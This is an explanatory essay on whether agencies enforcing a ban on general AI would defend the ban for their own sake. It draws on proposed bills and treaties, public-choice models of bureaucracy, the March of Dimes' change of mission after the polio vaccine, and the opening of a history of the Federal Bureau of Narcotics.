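# Institutional self-interest of agencies enforcing AI prohibitions

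## What a ban on general AI would have to enforce, and who would do it

A ban on general AI is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build AI that can do most kinds of cognitive work at or above human level. No country has such a ban, but since 2025 American legislators and a research institute in Berkeley have drafted several, which would give enforcement to new public bodies. An enforcement agency is any national or international body that issues licenses, conducts inspections or verifies compliance under a ban. Its sponsor is the legislature, government or group of states that funds it and can change its mandate. An agency whose budget, staff and mission depend on a prohibition may come to defend it for those reasons. The worry with AI is that the agency would resist any relaxation, from a higher threshold to full repeal, after the danger had passed.

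### General AI, tool AI and the compute threshold

A ban on general AI would leave tool AI legal, meaning AI for bounded tasks such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation. Artificial superintelligence is the stronger form of general AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. The main American bill has superintelligence in its name, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and under that wording the bill bans general AI too.

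Officials have no way to measure how general an AI system is, so the drafts use the amount of computation used to train it as a proxy. The law applies above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The House version of the American bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that figure, and about 30 models had done so by 2025, according to an estimate in the *Summary* of the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The treaty would set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁴.

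The proxy can fail in both directions, since a small model may be dangerous and a large one may do only one narrow task. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, therefore adds a test of expected capability to its limit of 10²⁵, and concedes that a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training. It also observes that narrow models often get better at their task by generalising, so a very strong image generator might learn to draw working computer code. An agency would have to judge such cases, so it would have some discretion however carefully the legislature wrote the law.

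### The four jobs of enforcement

Licensing starts before training. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations must report its code, data and estimated compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's agency, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The agency can then monitor the run and pause it. Under the American bill, companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and further approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Licensing agencies would need engineers who can read training code and check compute estimates, testers who can probe models for dangerous abilities, and lawyers to handle refusals.

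Tracking chips is closer to customs work. MIRI's proposal would require states to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities, and would have the agency track the sale and transfer of advanced chips. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them using essential machines from ASML. Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. An agency would need auditors, trade investigators and supply-chain analysts, few of whom would have to understand how a neural network learns.

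Site inspectors must determine whether chips are being used for training, which the ban restricts, or for inference, the running of a finished model, which it mostly permits. They must do this without copying the owner's secrets. If rival states do not trust the monitoring equipment, Barnett writes, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. He also discusses regular interviews with researchers about their work, since a ban that lasted more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. These tasks would require hardware-security engineers, resident inspectors, and interviewers who know the field well enough to notice an evasive answer. Some would need security clearances, because military data centres hold AI chips too.

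The last job is to lower the compute threshold as methods improve. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A system that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years at the low estimate, or in under seven months at the high one. Both the MIRI draft and the House bill provide for regular updates to the threshold. Those updates require researchers who can measure algorithmic progress, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

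Because of this arithmetic, an agency ordered to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach must keep asking for a lower threshold, and so for control over smaller machines and more people. Its remit would grow even if nobody who worked there cared about its size. A request for stricter limits is therefore poor evidence of self-interest, unless it goes further than the measured progress requires.

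### The proposals so far

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create the Coalition Technical Body under a council initially made up of the United States and China.

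Other bills would give existing departments part of the work without banning general AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

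None of these bodies existed at the start of December 2026. Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were still in committee in November and would lapse unless they passed before the 119th Congress ended in January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which improved the prospects of a new version. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for a pause and a ban the day after the elections. But federal policy, under Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* calls the rules that did apply a patchwork, with a voluntary federal process in the United States and binding duties under California law and the EU AI Act.

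The United Nations' scientific panel and governance dialogue assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). They do not inspect anything. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Any statement about how an AI enforcement agency would behave is therefore an inference from other agencies.

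### The claim in four premises

The claim that an agency would keep a ban alive for its own sake combines four premises:

1. The agency benefits from the ban.
2. It knows that it benefits.
3. It can influence whether the sponsor relaxes the ban.
4. It uses that influence even when relaxation would be right.

All four premises have to hold, so someone who gives each one an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴).

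Evidence on the first premise would come from agencies' budgets, staff numbers and legal powers before and after a comparable rule changed. The ban should be compared with whatever would replace it. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. If so, an agency might lose little if licensing replaced the ban, but a good deal if nothing did.

An organisation has no mind, so the second premise is about its leaders and staff. Internal memos, budget requests and private letters can show whether they connected the rule with their own position. A weaker version of the claim does not need this premise. An agency may attract people who already believe in the ban, and they may defend it without thinking about the budget. That would be a bias, perhaps a harmful one, but it would not be self-interest.

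Evidence on the third premise comes from decisions about whether to relax a rule. The relevant facts are who had the formal power to relax it, how much those people depended on the agency for information, and how often they overruled its advice.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it requires a standard, independent of the agency, for judging when relaxation was right. Documents showing that officials withheld or distorted evidence that the danger had shrunk would strongly support the premise. An agency's opposition to repeal would be only weak support, since an honest agency that correctly believed the danger persisted would also oppose repeal.

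Doubt about an agency's motives can weaken its warnings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest agency recommends keeping the ban 95 percent of the time when the danger persists and 10 percent of the time when it has passed. Its recommendation to keep the ban then multiplies the odds that the danger persists by 9.5. A purely self-interested agency always recommends keeping the ban, so its advice does not change the odds. A sponsor who thinks the two kinds of agency equally likely should multiply the odds by only about 1.8 after a recommendation to keep the ban. If the agency is in fact honest, its true warnings therefore lose most of their force. Advice to relax the ban keeps all of its weight, because in this model only the honest agency gives it.

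A sponsor cannot tell from an agency's advice alone whether it reflects the danger or the agency's own interests. It can check whether the agency said in advance which findings would change its view, and whether it changed its view when those findings appeared. It can also give the same data to outside experts whose jobs do not depend on the answer. The most informative cases are those where the actual danger supports different advice from the advice that would protect the agency's budget.

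### Who has warned of a permanent pause

The warning that a temporary halt to AI could last indefinitely dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. *The permanent pause?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, complained that the letter ignored public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials as people with interests of their own. It cited the Washington saying that nothing is "so permanent as the temporary" and asked whether the result might be a regulator "as good as the CDC", the American public-health agency. Of that year's warnings, this post comes closest to blaming the agency, but it doesn't explain how an agency would prolong a pause, and its remark about the CDC reads as a complaint about competence.

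A debate later in 2023 among people who all took the risk from AI seriously produced explanations other than institutional self-interest for why a pause might last too long. Scott Alexander surveyed it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett of *The Closing Window*) argued there that a pause might outlast its planners' intentions. He cited moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, and regulators so strict that the activity they oversaw nearly stopped. In the second case he did blame agencies, but for strictness, which can come from fear of an accident as easily as from concern for a budget. Nora Belrose blamed politics, predicting that when to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue detached from the state of safety research. She did not expect the pause to hold, however, because pressure to lift it would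 mount as countries outside it caught up.

Alexander reports a view that regulation fails predictably, by preventing good things along with bad ones, citing nuclear power, medicines and San Francisco housing. He overstates the nuclear case. He says that there has been no major American accident since 1975 and that the regulator stopped all construction until 2023, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and dozens of American plants entered service in the 1980s. The general pattern may still be right, and agencies need not be self-interested to produce it.

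David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory agency for AI, gave the most direct objection. He doubted that a policy "which was agreed to be irrelevant" would stay in place indefinitely. But it is disputed whether people would reach that agreement, since the agency may be able to prevent it if it supplies most of the evidence on whether the ban is still needed.

PauseAI addresses a related worry, which it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that rising public fear could make all AI development taboo or illegal. Here the cause is public opinion, with no agency involved. PauseAI replies that the pause should cover only the largest general models and that the conditions for resuming should be stated in advance. But it states the condition in two ways. One is a "broad consensus", technical and democratic, that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. The other is that provably safe AI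 has become possible. These are different conditions, because experts could reach a consensus without a proof, and a proof may never come.

Newer texts mostly set conditions of this sort or describe the opposite danger. The MIRI treaty would last until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) repeats, in its findings, a call to keep superintelligence illegal until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and public support. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked in September 2026 for a slowdown until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Peter Barnett worries that governments will wait until chips and algorithms have spread too far for any restraint to work. The House bill has the most concrete condition, but it applies only to the temporary pause on advanced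 systems, which ends once the new department is fully staffed and has made its safety rules. The other conditions do not specify who decides that they have been met, and an agency with access to the restricted models and the test results would be an obvious candidate.

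## Why an agency might want its ban to continue

Officials who decided whether the world still needed a ban on general AI would also be deciding the future of their own agency. They might want the ban to continue because their agency's funding or their own careers depend on it, because it gives them independence, or because they believe in it. Economists have written most about funding. The best-known model is by the American economist William Niskanen, who published it in 1968 and expanded it into a book in 1971.

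### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the head of a public agency tries to maximize its budget. He listed what officials might want, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage and ease of running the agency, and argued that all of these rise with the budget. He thought public-spirited officials would behave similarly, since a larger budget also makes it easier to improve things.

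His other assumption is that an agency offers its sponsor a whole programme for one budget, to take or leave, rather than charging by the item as a shop does. The sponsor knows what any amount of work is worth to it, but only the agency knows what the work costs. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the agency exploits this by finding the largest programme whose cost the sponsor would accept, then exaggerating the cost of anything smaller.

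As an example with invented numbers, suppose that Q inspections a year are worth 100Q − Q² to the sponsor and that each costs 60. An additional inspection is worth about 100 − 2Q, which falls as Q rises because inspectors visit the most suspicious sites first. At 20 inspections, this value equals the cost of 60, so 20 is the efficient number. The sponsor would get inspections worth 1,600 for 1,200, a gain of 400.

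The agency offers 40 inspections for 2,400 instead. They are worth 2,400 to the sponsor (4,000 − 1,600), so the sponsor has no reason to refuse. The last inspection costs 60 and is worth only about 20, but the sponsor's gain on the earlier ones covers the loss. The agency does twice as many inspections as it should, yet an auditor would find no waste because it does each one at the lowest possible cost.

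In Niskanen's own example, costs rise with output, and the bureau produces about two-thirds more than a competitive industry would. He also described a case in which the sponsor values the work so highly that the agency runs out of useful things to do before it runs out of money. If a frightening accident raised the value of inspections to 140Q − Q², the agency would stop at 70 inspections because another would add no value. Those 70 would be worth 4,900 and cost 4,200, leaving 700 to spend on something else. In the book, Niskanen concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsors.

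The model's result is less familiar when the danger fades. Each row below assumes that inspections are worth less but still cost 60 each, and that the sponsor can see the drop in value.

| Value of Q inspections | Efficient number | Number the agency gets | Agency's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q − Q² | 20 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 80Q − Q² | 10 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 70Q − Q² | 5 | 10 | 600 |
| 60Q − Q² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

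The agency is twice the right size at every level of danger, but it closes at the same point as an efficient agency would. When the value falls to 60Q − Q², even the first inspection is worth slightly less than it costs, so the sponsor would reject any take-it-or-leave-it offer. The model therefore predicts agencies that are too big but does not, on its own, predict that they will outlive the danger.

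The model produces persistence only if the sponsor is wrong about the danger. If the value has fallen to 60Q − Q² but the sponsor still believes it is 100Q − Q², the agency keeps its 40 inspections and its budget of 2,400, although those inspections are now worth only 800. Niskanen's agency can become too large just by hiding its costs, but that would not produce persistence. For that, the agency has to control what the sponsor knows about the threat, and whether it can do so depends on who else has access to the evidence.

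Niskanen predicted that officials would spend much of their time promoting their agency's work, because in his model an agency gains whenever its sponsor comes to value that work more. In the example, raising the value of inspections from 100Q − Q² to 110Q − Q² increases the budget by a quarter, from 2,400 to 3,000. He also thought that the agency's suppliers would help with the promotion, because an oversized agency buys more from them. For a ban on general AI, those suppliers might include the makers of chip-monitoring equipment.

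The most damaging criticism of the model concerns the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miller and Moe, two political scientists, treated the budget as the outcome of bargaining and found that budget-maximising officials do not necessarily produce too much. In their analysis, the legislature's own choices about oversight and internal organisation matter more than what officials want. In the inspection example, suppose that officials still want the largest budget, but the sponsor changes the form of the offer by asking for a price per inspection before deciding how many to buy. At a price of 60 it buys 20 and spends 1,200, at 70 it buys 15 and spends 1,050, and at 80 it buys 10 and spends 800. The agency therefore gets the largest budget by quoting its true cost of 60, and the sponsor buys the efficient number.

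### Comfort, interesting work and independence

Niskanen's critics also questioned whether officials want large budgets. A budget that only covers the cost of an agency's work leaves nothing over for the people who run it. In *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974), Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger proposed that officials maximise the discretionary surplus, the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of the work. Officials can spend this surplus on extra staff, better offices or projects they like. Niskanen accepted much of this in *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975), where he revised his theory so that officials pursue the discretionary budget instead of the total budget.

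In the inspection example, the surplus is largest at 20 inspections, the efficient number, for which the agency can charge 1,600 when the work costs 1,200. An agency that wanted the largest surplus would therefore do the right amount of work and keep 400 for itself. It would have no reason to ask for a wider remit, though it would dislike anyone who looked closely at its costs. It too would lose everything once the sponsor saw that inspections were no longer worth the 60 that each one costs.

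Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of the budget. They like analytical work in small teams close to ministers, and they dislike managing large numbers of people who do routine tasks. They reorganise the agency to keep the interesting work and hand the rest to contractors or other public bodies, a strategy Dunleavy called bureau-shaping. He also described a collective action problem in which junior staff gain most from a larger budget, through new posts and safer jobs, but have little influence over it, while senior officials have the influence but gain little.

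On Dunleavy's account, the heads of an AI enforcement agency would defend some parts of a ban more than others. They might readily give up counting chips in warehouses but fight to keep the testing of advanced models. A proposal to relax the ban by ending routine inspections but keeping the testing would appeal to them. But the inspectors would lose their jobs, so the agency might not have a single shared interest.

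Anthony Downs sorted officials into five types in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Climbers want promotion and power, and conservers want to keep the security and convenience they already have. Zealots are loyal to a particular policy, advocates to their organisation or its broader function, and statesmen to society as a whole. If the danger from general AI faded, a climber would probably look for a job elsewhere. A conserver would resist relaxing the ban because of the upheaval, and a zealot would resist because they believe in the ban itself. An advocate might accept the change if the agency received a new task, and a statesman would decide based on the evidence.

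Downs also thought an agency's mix of officials changes as it ages. Zealots often start an agency and climbers join while it is growing, but once growth slows, the climbers leave and conservers become more common. If he was right, officials who dislike change in general would be most common in an AI agency after it had existed for a long time, which is also when the safety problem is most likely to have been solved.

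In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson emphasised that agency heads want autonomy, meaning a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and little interference, and that they will sometimes refuse money to keep it. His examples included the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, which for decades avoided narcotics work that would have brought more agents and money, partly because the work would also have exposed agents to bribery.

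A ban could appeal to an agency by protecting its autonomy. A simple prohibition gives companies less to dispute than a licensing system, under which the agency must justify each refusal and defend it against appeals and lobbying. An agency that valued its independence might therefore prefer the ban even if licensing brought a larger budget. But it might also welcome a relaxation that relieved it of a controversial duty. Wilson's account gives no general prediction, because the agency's preference depends on who would interfere with it under each rule.

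### What the tests of budget maximisation found

If officials pursue larger budgets to raise their own salaries, pay should rise faster in agencies that grow faster. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, tested this on a random sample of American federal white-collar employees and found no significant positive relationship. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, describe the sample as 15,000 employees in 45 agencies, with pay data for 1980 and 1985. They controlled for employee characteristics that affect pay and tested whether earnings had risen more in agencies that had added more staff over the five years.

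Growth had a positive and statistically significant effect on salaries in only one of many versions of the test. In that version, doubling an agency's size would have raised its salaries by only 4.4 percent relative to an agency that did not grow. The effect was no longer significant when Johnson and Libecap left out the Department of Defense.

They then looked at the federal government as a whole. Between 1949 and 1990, the annual pay rises that Congress granted white-collar staff followed inflation and showed no significant link with growth in the number of staff. A comparison with state and local governments also suggests no link. State and local employment grew by 292 percent over those years and federal civilian employment by 63 percent, yet average federal pay stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times state and local pay.

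Civil service rules explain much of this. A national pay scale sets salaries, seniority weighs heavily in promotion, and outsiders can enter at many grades, so a new senior post may not go to someone already in the agency. The rules also protect most staff when an agency shrinks. Federal employees found ways to raise their pay that did not require a bigger agency. Their unions lobbied Congress for better terms for everyone, and supervisors reclassified jobs into higher grades. By 1985, reclassification had raised a typical salary about 3 percent beyond what Congress had authorised.

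These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary staff would defend a ban to get a pay rise. They are weaker evidence about the fear of losing a job altogether, because Johnson and Libecap compared agencies that grew at different rates and did not study agencies that closed. The results also may not apply to an international inspectorate, which would fall outside American civil service rules. But many of an AI agency's engineers could probably earn more at a company, and relaxing the ban would increase demand for their skills. Staff whose expertise has no use outside enforcement, such as specialists in treaty inspection, would have the most to lose.

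A related test is how public employees vote. If they want government to grow, they have an extra reason to turn out and to support candidates who will expand it. In the 1984 election, 77.1 percent of federal employees reported voting, against 65.2 percent of private-sector workers. But federal employees differ from other people in education, age and other traits that affect turnout. After allowing for these, Johnson and Libecap found that federal employees were 1.6 percent more likely to vote in 1984 and 1.1 percent less likely in 1986, and neither difference was significant. But state and local employees were 4 to 9 percent more likely to vote than comparable private workers.

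The main collection of evidence on the theory is *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by the political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion. In one of its studies, Blais, Blake and Dion asked whether public employees favour parties that want a larger state. For the United States, they treated a vote for the Democrats as a vote for a larger state. Johnson and Libecap report that public employees in the study leaned towards the Democrats, but that the link was modest at best. The measure is crude, since people vote Democratic for many reasons. Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld (1980) asked Michigan voters directly about spending and found that state employees, like the general electorate, wanted the state to spend less.

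Another chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), considers whether officials are responsible for the growth of government. It cites Thomas Borcherding's 1977 estimate that rising public demand, measured through income, wealth and population, explains only about half of that growth. Officials may account for some of the other half, but so may interest groups, elections, wars or errors in measuring demand. The unexplained half is therefore at most an upper limit on what budget-maximising by officials could explain.

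All of these studies except Kiewiet's concern ordinary employees, while Niskanen's theory is about the people at the top. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) examined members of the Senior Executive Service, who hold the highest career posts in the American federal government. It found that they generally wanted less government spending than the public did, even in their own departments' areas. What officials say in a survey may differ from what they request in a budget. Still, the result counts against a theory that treats the desire for a larger budget as universal. Looking back at his book, Niskanen (1996) conceded that its general approach was clearly incomplete.

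The tests weaken the case that a financial motive generally explains how people in agencies behave, especially those below the top. The motive could still matter in an agency whose head has tied their reputation to a growing budget. For the rest of the staff, commitment to the work is often the better explanation.

### Why agencies attract believers

The sociologist Max Weber expected officials to act out of duty. As *Bureaucracy and Development* recounts, he thought they gave their loyalty to the purpose of the office in exchange for a secure job. Modern economists have asked where such officials come from and whether an agency gets the ones it needs.

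Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that a sponsor should often want officials whose views differ from its own. An official has to work to find out whether a client deserves something, such as a visa or a clean tax record, and the sponsor cannot see how hard the official tries. Pay barely depends on what the official finds, so much of the official's motivation comes from feelings about the client. The 2004 working paper of the same title defines an official's satisfaction as the wage, minus the burden of effort, plus the client's benefit multiplied by v, which measures how much the official cares about the client.

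Whether a sponsor should prefer a high or a low v depends on whether clients want an accurate decision. Surgical patients do, because nobody wants an unnecessary operation, so the best doctors for them are sympathetic ones. A tax cheat, however, wants the inspector to miss something. An inspector who sympathised with taxpayers would have little reason to search the accounts, so the sponsor does better with a hostile one.

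Complaints give the sponsor another reason to hire hostile officials, who do not mind disappointing clients. Clients object when an official wrongly refuses them, and a supervisor can correct the mistake, but they say nothing when an official wrongly approves them. Because they can get the harmful mistakes corrected and keep the helpful ones, clients gain from careless officials.

A company that wanted to train a prohibited AI system would resemble the tax cheat. It would want approval whether or not the system was safe, and it would complain about a wrongful refusal but not about a wrongful approval. If Prendergast's argument applies, the legislature that sets up an AI agency should want inspectors who distrust AI companies. Even though hiring them would be sensible, their distrust could later make them reluctant to recognise that a class of systems had become safe.

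The sponsor cannot always choose staff by their views, however, because applicants know their own views and the sponsor does not. Prendergast shows that the job can then attract people from both extremes. Some share the sponsor's aims and want to do the work well. Others strongly oppose those aims and will accept lower pay for the chance to frustrate them from inside. People in the middle care less about the outcome and find the job less attractive. Raising pay brings in more of them, but it also attracts people who only want the money and will make little effort.

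This result complicates the prediction that a ban's enforcers would all be believers. Some engineers might join an AI agency to loosen the rules, or to limit the damage from a ban they thought was a mistake. The mix of staff would depend on how the agency screened applicants and on who stayed. Believers would have less reason to leave than people who hoped to relax the ban, who might find the daily work of enforcing it unpleasant and quit after a few years.

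### When the procedure replaces the purpose

Officials can also become attached to a rule without believing in its purpose or gaining from it. Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, described an early case in *Political Parties* (1911). Germany's Social Democratic Party built an organisation with paid officials, newspapers and funds in order to overthrow capitalism, but its leaders then avoided anything that might endanger the organisation, including revolution. The encyclopedia entry *goals-displacement* credits Michels as the first to notice this replacement of an organisation's original goals, and adds that the new goals often serve the interests of employees.

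Robert Merton, an American sociologist, gave an explanation that does not depend on such interests. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that bureaucracies need reliable officials, so they train people to follow rules exactly and reward them with promotion by seniority, salary increments and pensions. Over the years, officials may come to value the rule for its own sake and apply it where it no longer helps. They become timid and preoccupied with technicalities, and adapt badly when circumstances change. Their careers still matter to them, but they want to avoid blame more than to enlarge the agency.

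An agency could easily become attached to a compute threshold in this way, because inspectors can check a number more easily than they can judge a danger. Merton's goal displacement might lead the agency to keep refusing every training run above the threshold after researchers had shown how to make large models safe. It might also lead the agency to neglect a dangerous model trained below the threshold, so the ban could fail at its purpose while still in force.

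Goal displacement can even favour the people an agency is supposed to control. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation created in 1933 to develop a poor region of the American South. To gain local support, its leaders gave established farming organisations a share in running its agricultural programme, which Selznick called co-optation. The organisations protected the authority from its enemies, and in return the programme came to favour better-off farmers and gave up some of its conservation aims.

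In a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, Selznick (2015) warned again about co-optation that compromises too many of an organisation's goals and about separating means from moral ends. An AI agency that relied on large companies for engineers, data or political support could drift the same way. It might keep the ban in name while allowing its allies more and more exceptions, and checking only whether the ban was still law would not reveal the change.

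### The polio foundation after the vaccine

An organisation that achieves its purpose may adopt a new one, which sociologists call goal succession. The classic example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity now known as the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. It eventually had 3,100 local chapters and raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts, for research and patient care.

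In 1951, Jonas Salk also began using the foundation's money to develop the polio vaccine that would make it unnecessary. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that O'Connor compared himself that year to the head of General Motors and said that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He later hired Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare specialist, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. So its leaders understood that success threatened the organisation, but Baghdady and Maddock's history gives no sign that they slowed the vaccine down. Glasser interrupted his planning for 18 months to help run the trial that proved the vaccine worked.

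The planning was unusually thorough. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 Americans for the foundation about what they knew of it and which health problems they wanted someone to tackle. Researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new mission, covering both public need, with special attention to problems that other national agencies neglected, and what suited the foundation. The new problem had to threaten people of every class and region, because the foundation depended on small gifts from a very large number of donors.

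The leaders rejected geriatrics partly because they thought the chapters would find it dull, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have little to do. They chose arthritis and birth defects, which, like polio, disabled children and required rehabilitation. O'Connor said it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to disband an organisation with so much talent and experience. He may well have been right, but the criteria show that the organisation's own needs helped decide which disease it would fight next.

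David Sills, a Columbia sociologist, analysed the foundation in *The Volunteers* (1957), published after the vaccine but before O'Connor announced the new programme. A notice of the book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine singles out its last chapter, on what happens to an organisation that has already fulfilled its function. Sills was interested in how members shape an organisation's character and determine its future. After 1958, donors turned out to have at least as much say in that future as members did.

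Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954. They began to fall sharply after the vaccine proved effective in April 1955, and kept falling for ten years. The announcement of the broader programme in July 1958 did not help, because few donors understood the renamed National Foundation's new purpose. By 1959 chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. O'Connor ended the payments for polio patients in 1960, and many volunteers left. Donations did not rise again until 1965, after the foundation had given up arthritis to another charity and concentrated on birth defects, and they did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s.

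The donors behaved like the well-informed sponsor in the last row of the inspection table. They could see that polio was disappearing, and they stopped paying for the fight against it even though the foundation wanted to survive. But a vaccine's success is unusually visible, because parents can see that fewer children are falling ill. Few people could judge for themselves whether a new method had made general AI safe.

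The case also suggests that an organization can want to survive without wanting its original problem to continue. The foundation's leaders could look for another disease to work on, so they did not need to exaggerate the danger from polio. A charity's board can make that change itself, but a public agency usually needs new legislation to take on a different task, and an international agency needs its member states to agree. An AI agency that could not change its mandate would have more reason to defend the ban than one that could move to other useful work.

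### Why belief is harder to correct than self-interest

An official's belief that a ban is preventing a catastrophe can last much longer than a financial motive for keeping it, which ends when the official leaves the job or finds a better one. An inspector who spent ten years enforcing the ban may go on defending it from a university post or a campaign group, and may be more persuasive there because they have nothing obvious to gain. Governments might overcome a financial objection to relaxing the ban by offering a transfer to another department, guaranteed pay or an early pension, but none of these would give an official who believes in the ban any reason to think that the danger has passed.

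Conflict-of-interest rules would not detect the problem either, because they cover shares, fees and job offers, and an official who sincerely believes in the ban could pass such a check honestly. Law & Liberty's *Are Bureaucrats Free of Cognitive Bias?* criticizes much of the economics literature on human error for assuming that private citizens make mistakes and officials do not. Officials who chose their work because they believe in it, and who work with colleagues who did the same, are probably at least as prone to such mistakes as anyone else.

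A person can reason perfectly well and still hold a belief after seeing strong evidence against it. Suppose researchers announce a finding that is ten times more likely if the danger from general AI has passed than if it persists. A legislator who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance that the danger persists at about 9 percent. An official who had been 99 percent sure that it persisted would still be about 91 percent sure. Both have treated the evidence correctly, but they would give opposite advice. The official would need a second, independent finding of the same strength to drop to about 50 percent.

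A successful ban would make evidence about the danger scarce. If no catastrophe happens, supporters can credit the ban and opponents can say the danger was never real. A decade without one fits both explanations equally well, so it should not change anyone's mind. Evidence would have to come from research on restricted systems, which the ban would limit.

*What's the damage?*, an economics paper by Voss and Lingens, models a government that relies on an environmental agency to learn how harmful an activity is. The agency cares more about the environment than the government does, so it is tempted to overstate the damage. The government's best contract counters this by rewarding the agency when it truthfully reports that the damage is low. In the model, the agency also influences policy more when the damage is more uncertain. An AI agency would therefore have a good deal of influence, since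 the damage from AI is very uncertain.

A sponsor could apply the idea to a ban by promising an AI agency new work or credit if it reported that the danger had fallen. The reward would counter the temptation to exaggerate, which a believer may feel as strongly as a careerist. It would not change the report of an official who sincerely thinks the damage is high. It might even do harm by tempting less committed colleagues to declare general AI safe too early.

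Whether an official would want the ban to continue after the danger had passed depends largely on why they support it. Someone who supports it because general AI might kill people wants the danger to end and can say in advance what evidence would show that it had. Such a person may be stubborn, but the polio foundation's researchers were just as committed and still worked to end polio. An official who thinks machines should never do most human work, however safely, holds that view because of their values, and no safety test could change it. Both would defend the ban in the same words while the danger lasted, so the sponsor might not learn which one it had employed until the evidence of safety arrived.

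## The Federal Bureau of Narcotics and the campaign for marijuana prohibition

The Federal Bureau of Narcotics enforced American drug laws from 1930 to 1968 and backed the first federal law against marijuana, the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937. Sociologists later disagreed about its motives. Howard Becker argued that its officials were pursuing a moral cause, while Donald Dickson argued that they were trying to reverse a budget cut. Some historians think both overstated the Bureau's role, because pressure for a law also came from elsewhere.

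### From state laws to a federal tax

Congress created the Bureau through *An Act To create in the Treasury Department a Bureau of Narcotics* (1930). Its main job was to enforce the Harrison Act of 1914, which controlled opiates and cocaine by taxing and registering everyone who dealt in them. Harry Anslinger, its commissioner until 1962, had started out as a railroad investigator. ABA Journal's *Sept. 25, 1930* recounts that he replaced Levi Nutt, whose family faced accusations of ties to the gangster Arnold Rothstein. The DEA Museum puts the new Bureau's first budget at $1,712,998.

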